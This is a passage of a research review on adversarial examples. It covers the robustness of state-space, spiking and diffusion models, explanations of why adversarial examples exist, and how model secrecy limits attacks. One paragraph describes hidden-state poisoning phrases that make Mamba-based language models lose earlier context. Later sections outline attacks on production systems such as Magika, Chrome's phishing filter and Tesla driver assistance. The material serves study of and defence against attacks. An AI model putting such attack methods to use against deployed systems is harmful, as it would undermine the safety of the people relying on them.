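The state-space models lead clearly only at the smallest size. A 20-step PGD attack reduced the accuracy of every model in the table almost to zero, so their advantage there holds only against a weak attack. However, Malik and colleagues did find them ahead at smaller perturbation budgets, much as Bai's team had found with transformers.

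Adversarial training doesn't make any one model class consistently the most robust. A small VMamba, which is a state-space model, did best on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but vision transformers beat it on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* that pure state-space models gained little from adversarial training. Adding attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate distant parts of an input, helped but also made the models overfit to the attacks used in training.

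A Mamba model's running summary of the text, its hidden state, also creates a weakness. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes short phrases that overwrite the hidden state, so the model loses information from earlier in the text. Some of these phrases made retrieval collapse even in Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba and transformer layers. Pure transformers, which can refer back to earlier text directly, did not collapse on the same test.

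### Size, pretraining data and ensembles

Larger models did better in most of the FGSM results above. Under FGSM, the base ViT kept about ten times the accuracy of the tiny one, but PGD removed almost all of it. Without adversarial training, size mostly affects how an image classifier handles weak attacks or very small budgets. In language models, where attacks are less efficient, Howe and colleagues found that size helped on some tasks but not others.

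More pretraining data doesn't remove the vulnerability. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compared two vision transformers as the image encoder of a multimodal assistant. The larger one, pretrained on the 21,000-category version of ImageNet, did better on unaltered pictures but had minimal resistance to white-box attacks. The smaller one was adversarially trained on only the standard 1,000-category version and was moderately robust.

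Ensembles average the outputs of several models, and an attacker who has all the models can follow the gradient of that average. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues showed that combining several weak defences didn't produce a strong one. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including an ensemble that trained its networks to disagree on wrong answers and another that mixed networks of different numerical precision.

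The results for trees are similar. On the breast cancer data, Chen's team found an exact average distance of 0.173 for a single tree and 0.201 for a boosted model with four trees. On diabetes data, the distance fell from 0.060 for one tree to 0.047 for twenty.

### Spiking networks and diffusion classifiers

In a spiking network, each neuron adds up its input over time and sends a pulse, called a spike, when the total passes a threshold. *MPD-SGR* (2025) describes these networks as more resilient to noise and attacks than ordinary ones, partly because the spikes filter out small disturbances.

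The robustness of spiking neural networks is difficult to test, because a neuron's firing threshold has no useful gradient. Training substitutes a smooth slope, called a surrogate gradient (unrelated to surrogate models), and many studies used the same slope for the attack. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make a network seem more robust than it is, and tries several slopes in turn until one succeeds, which made attacks significantly more effective. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) instead adapts the slope to each neuron's accumulated input, so that the gradient doesn't vanish.

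Some spiking networks learn through random feedback connections rather than ordinary backpropagation, which also hides the gradient. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that attacks using the network's own learning signals could be ineffective, and built a separate differentiable version of the network to attack.

*MPD-SGR* defends spiking networks by reducing the surrogate gradient, on the theory that a smaller gradient means smaller errors under attack. That may help, but it also weakens any attack that relies on the same gradient. The claim that spiking networks are naturally robust therefore remains unproven, and much of the earlier evidence for it came from unsuitable attacks.

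There is stronger evidence that diffusion classifiers are less vulnerable. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and some versions take a class such as "cat" as a hint. To classify a picture, the user adds noise to it, runs the model once with each class as the hint, and picks the class for which the model predicts the noise best. In 2023, Huanran Chen and colleagues reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a classifier of this kind, which they tested with attacks adapted to it. It had no adversarial training, but its accuracy is about the same as that of the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench.

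However, the result comes from the method's inventors, and gradients are hard to compute through so many noisy steps. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim showed that better attacks considerably lowered the robust accuracy of DiffPure, a related defence that had also looked strong at first.

### Do people have adversarial examples?

In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made to fool neural networks also affect people. They added a layer to each of ten image networks to imitate the eye's blurred vision away from the centre of gaze. They then made each example to fool all ten networks at once, with an L∞ budget of 32/255. Participants saw a picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further visual processing, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

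People made more mistakes when the attack favoured the wrong answer than when the researchers added the same pattern of changes upside down, so the extra mistakes weren't just an effect of noise. When the picture showed neither of the two classes, people tended to choose the one the attack favoured.

In a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture, such as a vase, and had to say which looked more like a cat, although neither did. One version contained changes designed to make networks classify it as a cat. People reliably chose that version more than half the time, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

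A small bias in a forced choice is very different from a confident mistake. If people choose the expected picture 55% of the time, the changes could have decided one choice in ten while people guessed the other nine. That could happen without anyone believing that the vase was a cat. An ordinary classifier under a white-box attack gives the wrong label for nearly every picture, often with high confidence.

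The comparison also favours people because both experiments used transfer attacks, since nobody has a brain's parameters and no participant could answer thousands of queries about nearly identical pictures. A better surrogate can make such attacks much more effective. In 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found that small image changes designed using ordinary networks barely affected what people reported seeing, while changes of similar size designed using adversarially trained networks often altered it.

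Whether those pictures are adversarial examples for people depends partly on the definition. If a change makes nearly everyone see a different animal, even after a good look, it has arguably changed the correct answer too. The brief-viewing experiment avoids this problem because people can look at the same picture for longer and see that the first answer was wrong.

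## Why are adversarial examples so common?

Researchers don't agree on why adversarial examples are so common. A good explanation has to account for five observations. Adversarial examples lie very close to almost every input, random noise of the same size rarely produces one, and gradient attacks find them easily. One fixed pattern can fool a model when added to most images, and separately trained models often make the same mistakes.

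The main explanations involve the near-linear behaviour of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, patterns in the data that people ignore, and the way networks store many features in few dimensions. Several of these could be true at once.

### One pattern that fools a network on most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that changes a network's label for most images when added to them. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images. If the pattern doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and trims the pattern to stay within the allowed size.

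"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute a single pattern for each of six networks, with an L∞ budget of 10/255. When added to a separate set of 50,000 images, the patterns changed 77.8% to 93.7% of the predicted labels, depending on the network. A pattern made from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, still changed more than 30% of labels for GoogLeNet. A pattern made on VGG-19 changed 53.6% to 73.5% of labels on the other five networks.

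Universal perturbations are larger than changes designed for one picture but much smaller than the random noise that would have the same effect. The table gives approximate L2 lengths, with colour values from 0 to 255. The last figure follows from the paper's estimate for random noise.

| What the length describes | L2 length |
|---|---|
| An average ImageNet picture | 50,000 |
| Random noise that would change the label of a typical picture | 20,000 |
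| The universal perturbation | 2,000 |
| The smallest change designed for one picture | 50 |

On the network CaffeNet, random noise with a length of 2,000 changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same length changed 85%.

The smallest adversarial change to a picture is at right angles to the nearby decision boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that these directions were closely related across pictures. If they were unrelated, a universal perturbation would do no better than noise. The researchers then took the 100 directions that best summarised the ones they had found, and a random combination of those 100 changed the labels of 38% of new images. Most pictures therefore share a fairly small set of harmful directions, although this doesn't explain why networks have them.

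### How errors can be close but hard to hit

Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions of the input space. Once they had moved a picture far enough in the right direction, it usually stayed misclassified as they moved it further. This contradicted an early idea that adversarial examples are scattered in tiny pockets, as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers.

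It may seem odd that random noise misses such large regions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this with a flat decision boundary at a distance d from a picture. Suppose the noise adds an independent random amount to every colour value, with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, then

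d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, if σ is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale and the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of 0.23. The total length of the noise is about σ√n, where n is the number of values in the picture. This is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, it is 38.8, or 167 times that distance. The model still classifies most noisy copies correctly because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary.

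Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024, so the distance to one wrong class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

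The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a firmer result for pictures that already contain noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This holds for any shape of decision boundary, and a flat boundary gives the largest typical distance. For these pictures, a model can increase the typical distance beyond this limit only by making fewer errors in noise.

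This explains the first two observations well, that errors are close and that noise rarely hits them. It doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise, or why different networks make the same ones. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits is also an exception to the link between noise and adversarial examples. It became more robust to small attacks but no better at handling noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its decision boundary being far from flat.

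### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, the same property that the fast gradient sign method exploits. This explains why a single gradient step often works. It also predicts universal perturbations, because a linear classifier with two classes has the same gradient everywhere, so one pattern lowers the score of every picture in a class.

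Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer because different networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a maxout network and showed them to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to learned points. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. These results support the linear explanation, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that it doesn't account for all the shared mistakes.

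However, linearity alone isn't enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose one class contains dark pictures, with every pixel value chosen at random between 0 and 0.5, and the other contains light pictures, with values between 0.5 and 1. A linear classifier can separate them by average brightness. To fool it, an attacker has to change each value by about 0.25, or 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. This is true for pictures of any size, because the classifier's margin grows in proportion to the attacker's influence.

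A linear classifier is fragile when it relies on many weak signals that an attacker can reverse with small changes, so the linear explanation is incomplete without an account of which signals networks use. Networks are also not linear across the full range of a typical perturbation budget, which is why PGD works much better than a single gradient step.

### Does high-dimensional geometry make them inevitable?

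In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task with a known correct answer: telling apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet PGD found errors even when it had to keep each point on the sphere it started on. On the inner sphere, these errors were an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

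They proved that for any model that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. With 1% errors and 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Even if a model packs all its errors into a cap around one pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, so it is close to most other points.

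The trained networks came close to this limit, which suggests that better placement of their errors would have made little difference. But the limit doesn't apply to a model with no errors. With enough data, a simpler network designed for the task learned a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for pictures, treating each one as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Take any class to which a classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

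1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the highest density of the class, relative to the density of pictures spread evenly over the whole cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and at least 99.97% of its pictures are either already misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a picture that is. This distance is very short, since opposite corners of the cube for CIFAR-10 pictures are 55 apart.

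The result depends on U being small, but U is probably large for photographs. Even for the dark pictures in the brightness example, where each value uses half its range, U is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, at CIFAR-10 size. The formula then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18, while typical L2 budgets for CIFAR-10 are around 0.5. The brightness classifier is in fact robust, since fooling it takes an L2 change of about 14. Real photographs are even more concentrated than these artificial pictures, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

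Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the geometry of the sphere alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

Human vision is another reason to doubt these geometric arguments. A theorem that covers every classifier would also cover people, who recognise photographs without being fooled by such small changes. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, are therefore most interested in cases where a robust classifier exists but networks are still vulnerable. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, add that the geometric arguments show that errors are nearby but don't explain why one gradient step can find them.

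### Networks with random weights

Daniely and Schacham looked for the cause in the network instead of the data. They considered networks with random weights and ReLU activations, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The network has a single output, whose sign gives the class. For any fixed picture x with d values, they proved that following the gradient almost certainly reverses the sign within a distance of order

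‖x‖ / √d,

up to logarithmic factors, as d grows. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, 1/√d is about 0.26%. The actual change could be several times larger, because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

The proof compares the output with its gradient. Suppose the picture is scaled to length √d. The random positive and negative weights largely cancel, so the output is of order 1 in size, apart from a logarithmic factor. The gradient's length is at least some constant everywhere in the area around the picture. An attacker can therefore change the output's sign by following the gradient for a short distance.

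Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to separate odd from even digits, using images scaled to a length of 28. Most images needed a change of a few units to flip the network's answer. This is a considerable fraction of 28, as expected for images with only 784 values.

Later work removed many of the restrictions. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) showed that random networks with a fixed number of layers, which can have many different widths, are almost linear around a typical picture. This supports Goodfellow's explanation. They also showed that if the number of layers grows quickly enough with the size of the picture, a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples.

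Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and allowed many other activation functions. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this line of work to convolutional networks.

These theorems describe networks before training, and training could remove the weakness. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that the weakness can remain after training if all the training data lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full input space, like points on a sheet of paper in a room. Training never changes the parts of the first layer's weights that are perpendicular to the sheet, because the training examples have no component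 in those directions. These parts keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit by moving a picture off the sheet.

Under certain conditions, a single direction (or its reverse, depending on the class) can provably flip the network's answer for any picture in the subspace. The required length of the perturbation varies with the picture and is small if the network's output isn't too large. This would explain universal perturbations, at least in such networks.

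The proof covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, and it requires more unused dimensions than neurons. Real pictures fit the assumption about the data only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variation, but the others account for the remaining 5%. Melamed and colleagues leave data on curved surfaces as an open problem.

If leftover random weights are the cause, making them smaller should make the network more robust. The team proved that starting with smaller weights, or penalizing large weights during training, reduces the gradient in directions that leave the data subspace. They also tested smaller starting weights on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The network became more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks that left the subspace, but hardly more robust to attacks within it.

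Random starting weights are a poor explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks start from independent weights, the directions left over from those weights should be nearly unrelated, so a change that exploits them in one network should seldom fool the other. Adversarial examples that transfer probably exploit something both networks learned from their data.

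### Useful patterns that people ignore

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. An image class may have faint textures that help to identify it, and a classifier trained only for accuracy has every reason to use them. For two classes with labels y of −1 and +1, they call a feature f useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0,

meaning that the feature tends to match the label. It is non-robust if an attacker can make it stop matching with a small change to the picture.

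Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such features:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 picture, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Use an ordinary network's gradients to change the picture until the network labels it "cat", with an L2 budget of 0.5.
3. Save the result with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network only on these pictures.
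5. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The labels in the new training set look random to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something from the altered pictures that also identifies real cats.

In a harder version, every picture got the label of the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned from what the pictures visibly showed would get ordinary pictures wrong, but the new network labelled 43.7% of them correctly. Gabriel Goh later found that some of the success with random labels could have come from robust features that the attack had slightly changed, but that this explained very little of the result in the harder version.

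The explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures can learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the altered pictures, then trained five types of network on them. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ordinary adversarial examples from ResNet-50.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples exploit faults of one network and contain no useful pattern for another to learn. He designed an attack to fool one network without fooling others trained on the same task. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, the new network did no better than guessing on ordinary pictures.

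Nakkiran also built a task with no useful non-robust features. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and some had the wrong label. As in the brightness example, a simple robust solution existed, but an ordinary network trained on these pictures still had adversarial examples because it had also fitted the noise and the wrong labels. Adversarial examples can therefore come from ordinary overfitting as well as from non-robust features.

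### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Networks may also become vulnerable through the way they store what they learn. A layer with 500 numbers can represent more than 500 features, such as fur or wheels, if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because few features are usually present at once, but each feature slightly affects the readings of others.

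Consider a network that has to store the evidence for three animals in two numbers. It gives "cat" the direction (1, 0), "dog" the direction (0, 1) and "frog" the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A picture with evidence of 1.0 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.2 for frog produces

1.0 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 1) + 0.2 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.76).

The cat reading is 0.88 and the dog reading is 0.76, so the network correctly outputs "cat". If an attacker raises the frog evidence from 0.2 to 0.3, the cat reading falls to 0.82 and the dog reading rises to 0.84, so the network outputs "dog". The cat evidence is still by far the strongest, and the attacker hasn't changed the dog evidence.

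Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, presented at the ICML conference, worked out the best attack on small linear networks of this kind. The networks had to decide which of k classes had the most evidence after squeezing the input into m numbers. To move the answer from class j to class k with the smallest L2 change, the attacker uses

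δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where Wₑ is the matrix that squeezes the input, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. An unrelated class changes the result whenever its direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ, as "frog" does in the example.

The changes PGD found closely matched this formula. Their average cosine similarity with it was 0.97 when six classes were encoded in two numbers, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 in thirty. Random directions had a similarity of 0. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient that PGD follows, so the two would match whether or not the directions overlapped.

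In the other, more informative experiments, networks with as many dimensions as classes learned directions that didn't overlap, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell when the number of classes increased but the number of dimensions stayed the same.

Stevinson and colleagues also changed which features often appeared together in the training data. Networks arrange their directions to limit interference between such features, so stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements. The table shows how these correlations affected transfer between networks trained from different random starts.

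| Correlations in the training data | Arrangements across networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varied widely | 5% |
| Features linked in pairs | Partly alike | 33% |
| All features linked in a ring | Almost identical | 98% |

The same changes to an input can work best against two networks even if the networks' directions look different. This happens if one network's directions are a rotated copy of the other's, because rotation doesn't change the overlaps between directions.

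The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson's team trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final answer on CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of the other eight classes. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

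Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have plenty of room for ten class directions but are still very easy to fool, so overlap between those directions can't be the main cause in most of them. When strong penalties on large weights made networks use far fewer dimensions than they had, the correlation rose as high as 0.79. Earlier layers may also store many overlapping features with no class label, but those are much harder to identify. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

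In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025), Gorton and Lewis argued that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The average overlap between features in one ordinary network was about twice that in its adversarially trained counterpart.

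For larger networks, researchers used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a small number of features. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 than on the ordinary version, as one would expect if adversarial training had reduced superposition. In the ordinary network's last group of layers, the average number of active features was 126 for unaltered pictures, 128 for one-step FGSM examples and 351 for PGD examples.

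This evidence is indirect because it uses an autoencoder's error as a stand-in for superposition. Gorton and Lewis also couldn't change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether its robustness changed. In their small networks, some arrangements of features were unexpectedly robust, so the amount of superposition isn't the only thing that matters.

### Which explanations can be true together?

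Most of these explanations address different parts of the question. Near-linearity explains why small changes add up and why attackers can use gradients to find them. The data and the network's internal arrangement help determine which directions are harmful. Montanari and Wu note that non-robust features are compatible with near-linearity. For example, a faint texture spread across a whole picture is a weak signal that a nearly linear model would add up.

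Superposition and non-robust features are also compatible explanations, but they differ on where the weakness lies. Ilyas and colleagues treated fragility as a property of a pattern in the data, whereas Stevinson's team argues that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because adversarial changes activate mixtures of features that are useful for real pictures, but nobody has tested this directly.

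Whether an adversarial example transfers to other networks probably depends on which weakness the attack uses. Many networks would share weaknesses that come from common patterns in the data or similar arrangements of features, but weaknesses that come from random starting weights or overfitting would be specific to one network. An attack that follows one network's gradient can use both kinds at once, which may be why extra steps on a surrogate can make an example less effective against other networks.

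The main disagreement is over whether adversarial examples are avoidable. If the strongest geometric theorems applied to photographs, every imperfect classifier would misclassify some image close to most photographs. Under the other explanations, a robust classifier could exist that ordinary training fails to find. Human vision and the partial success of adversarial training both support that view, but neither shows how robust an artificial classifier could become. No one has measured how much each cause contributes in a full-sized network, where an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the image.

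## How much does keeping a model secret protect it?

Secrecy does little to protect an undefended image model, because an attacker can make up for most of the missing information with a similar public model or a thousand queries. Secrecy protects adversarially trained models much better. Published attacks have also done poorly against the secret systems in commercial cars, although secrecy is only part of the reason.

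### Undefended models

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly querying a model makes up for not knowing its parameters. They ran the score-based Square Attack on undefended classifiers and recorded their accuracy after 100 and 1,000 queries per image.

| Queries per picture | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 80.4% |
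| 100 | 36.6% | 49.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 17.9% |

An attacker who has the parameters can cut the accuracy of such models to about 0%. On CIFAR-10, an attacker without them can do almost as well with 1,000 queries, which would have cost $2.40 at Clarifai's 2018 price. Attacks on ImageNet models take more queries.

An attacker who can't query the model may do just as well with a good surrogate. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget in most transfer studies. Square Attack, which queries the model, changed the model's answer on 79% of pictures. LGV, a transfer attack, changed it on 90%. LGV trains a surrogate for a few extra rounds with large steps, saves several versions during that training and uses them all to make its examples.

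The surrogate was a wider version of ResNet-50, so the attacker knew almost everything about the target except its exact parameters. A target with an unusual design or private training data would probably be harder to fool this way.

### Adversarially trained models

Djilani and colleagues ran the same attacks on defended models from RobustBench. The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded at 4/255. Swin-L is a large vision transformer whose adversarial training also included extensive pretraining and heavily varied training pictures.

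| The attacker has | Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | AutoAttack | No result | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Scores | Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Labels | SignFlip | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Surrogates and queries | TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Surrogates and queries | BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
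| A surrogate only | LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Secrecy made a large difference on the defended ResNet-50. The attacker with the parameters succeeded almost three times as often as the best attacker without them, and about 15 times as often as the attacker with only a surrogate model. Giving BASES and TREMBA four times as much computation didn't close the gap. Even at a perturbation limit of 16/255, only Square Attack, SignFlip and TREMBA succeeded on more than 20% of pictures.

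The surrogates in these tests were all undefended, which put the attacker at a disadvantage. Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of different networks on 1,000 pictures and found that defended networks had gradients more similar to each other's than to those of undefended networks. When they added defended surrogates to BASES, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, about half of AutoAttack's rate with access to the parameters. Part of that increase may have come from one surrogate, a smaller version of Swin-L that the same team had trained.

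Against the undefended ResNet-50, the same surrogates cut BASES's success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence can try both kinds of surrogate, unless a failed first attempt would reveal the attack.

Models that resist AutoAttack also tend to resist black-box attacks. One exception was the model in second place on the leaderboard, which combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older models with basic adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the attacks worked on the ordinary network, which resembled the surrogate models used to create them.

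### A defence that relies on secrecy

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist an attacker who has its parameters, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues asked whether a secret model would lose less accuracy if it were trained to resist a weaker attacker. Their attacker downloads a public model, runs a known attack on it and sends the altered pictures to the target, but can't train a surrogate model or make many queries.

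This attacker has a limited number of options. With 24 public models and 11 attacks, there are 264 combinations. PubDef makes adversarial examples on three or four of the public models before training begins. In its simplest version, it then trains the new model to minimise

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y),

where x′ is a version of the picture x altered to fool one of the public models, chosen at random. Standard adversarial training has to find a new x′ against the current model at every step. PubDef prepares its examples once, so by Sitawarin and colleagues' estimate, 50 rounds of training take about half as much computation.

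The choice of public models matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their defense using one ordinary model, one or two adversarially trained ones, and one trained to handle blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures. On CIFAR-10, the defense was 88.6% accurate under the most successful of the 264 attacks. Leaving out the model trained on corrupted pictures reduced accuracy to 56.9%, while using all 24 models raised it only about one percentage point above 88.6%.

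The table compares PubDef with adversarial training on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 for both. The undefended model's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 80.4%.

| Attacker | Accuracy with adversarial training | Accuracy with PubDef |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Best of the 264 transfer attacks | 36.2% | 63.0% |
| Square Attack, 100 queries | 58.4% | 55.1% |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries | 57.6% | 32.3% |
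| Has the parameters | 35.0% | 0% |

PubDef lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by only 1.8 percentage points, but its lead over adversarial training in the second row is probably misleading. The 24 public models include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that appears to be the one in the comparison. If so, the attacker had its parameters, which would explain why the network's accuracy fell to 36.2%, close to the 35.0% that RobustBench reports for an attacker with full access. By contrast, the transfer attacks by Djilani and colleagues, made on undefended surrogates, changed fewer than 3% of the same network's answers.

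A company that adversarially trained its own model and kept it secret would therefore probably do much better than 36.2% against these attacks. PubDef's more reliable advantage is its accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 15.6 points higher.

PubDef also needs other measures to stop query attacks. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to every query raised this to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% for an adversarially trained model with the same noise. But the noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%, removing most of its advantage. An attacker could average out the noise by repeating each query, but this would make the attack slower and easier to detect.

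### How a model stops being secret

Attackers can get around secrecy in several ways, which give them different amounts of information.

| What happens | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes the parameters | Exact gradients and unlimited queries |
| A secret system uses a public component | Exact gradients for that component |
| The model runs on the user's device | Unlimited queries, and the parameters if the attacker can extract them |
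| Someone steals the parameters | The same access as for a published model |
| The attacker copies the model through its answers | An approximate surrogate |

A company that uses a downloaded model unchanged has very little secrecy, even if it never names the model. An attacker can make adversarial examples using each popular public model and see which ones fool the company's system.

Many companies keep the complete system secret but build it partly from public components, which can give an attacker enough to work with. The attack on Qwen2-Audio, for example, needed only the gradients of its audio encoder. Gmail's malware scanner uses an open-source model called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika in 90% of cases,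 so the file went to the wrong detector. The attack didn't need the detectors' parameters. Google has since deployed a more robust version of Magika.

Models that run on phones, browsers or cars are harder to keep secret, because the attacker owns a copy. In 2016, Bin Liang and colleagues extracted most of the important rules from the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser and used them to get phishing pages past it. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab took control of the driver-assistance computer in a Tesla, studied its software, and found that a few small stickers on the road could make the car steer towards the opposite lane.

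Stealing a model immediately gives an attacker full white-box access to it. Retraining the model only partly repairs the damage, because the stolen version has the same design as its replacement and probably much of the same training data, so it remains an excellent surrogate.

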